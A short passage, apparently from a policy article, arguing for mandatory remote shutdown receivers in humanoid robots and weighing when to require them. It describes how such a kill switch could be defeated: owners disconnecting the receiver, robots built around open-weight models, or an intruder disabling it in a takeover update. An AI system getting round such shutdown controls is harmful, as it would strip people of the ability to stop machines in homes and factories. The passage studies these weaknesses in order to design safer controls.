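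Such a rule would ordinarily apply only to new robots, and governments could impose it at the point of sale. The FCC could have done this in July 2026, but it barred new foreign models instead. Vermeer and colleagues argue for acting early because designs are easier to change while the industry is small. Global Times reports that China alone produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Adding a receiver and a tested safe stop to machines already in homes and factories would be much harder than building them into new ones.

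Owners who intend to do harm are the most likely to escape the rule. Someone planning an attack can open the robot and disconnect the receiver, or build a robot without one around an open-weight model. The receiver is more useful in the case that most worries Vermeer and colleagues, in which an intruder takes over thousands of robots from innocent owners who had no reason to remove the receiver. But it has to be on a separate circuit that the robot's main software can't switch off. Otherwise, the intruder could disable it in the same update that takes over the robot.
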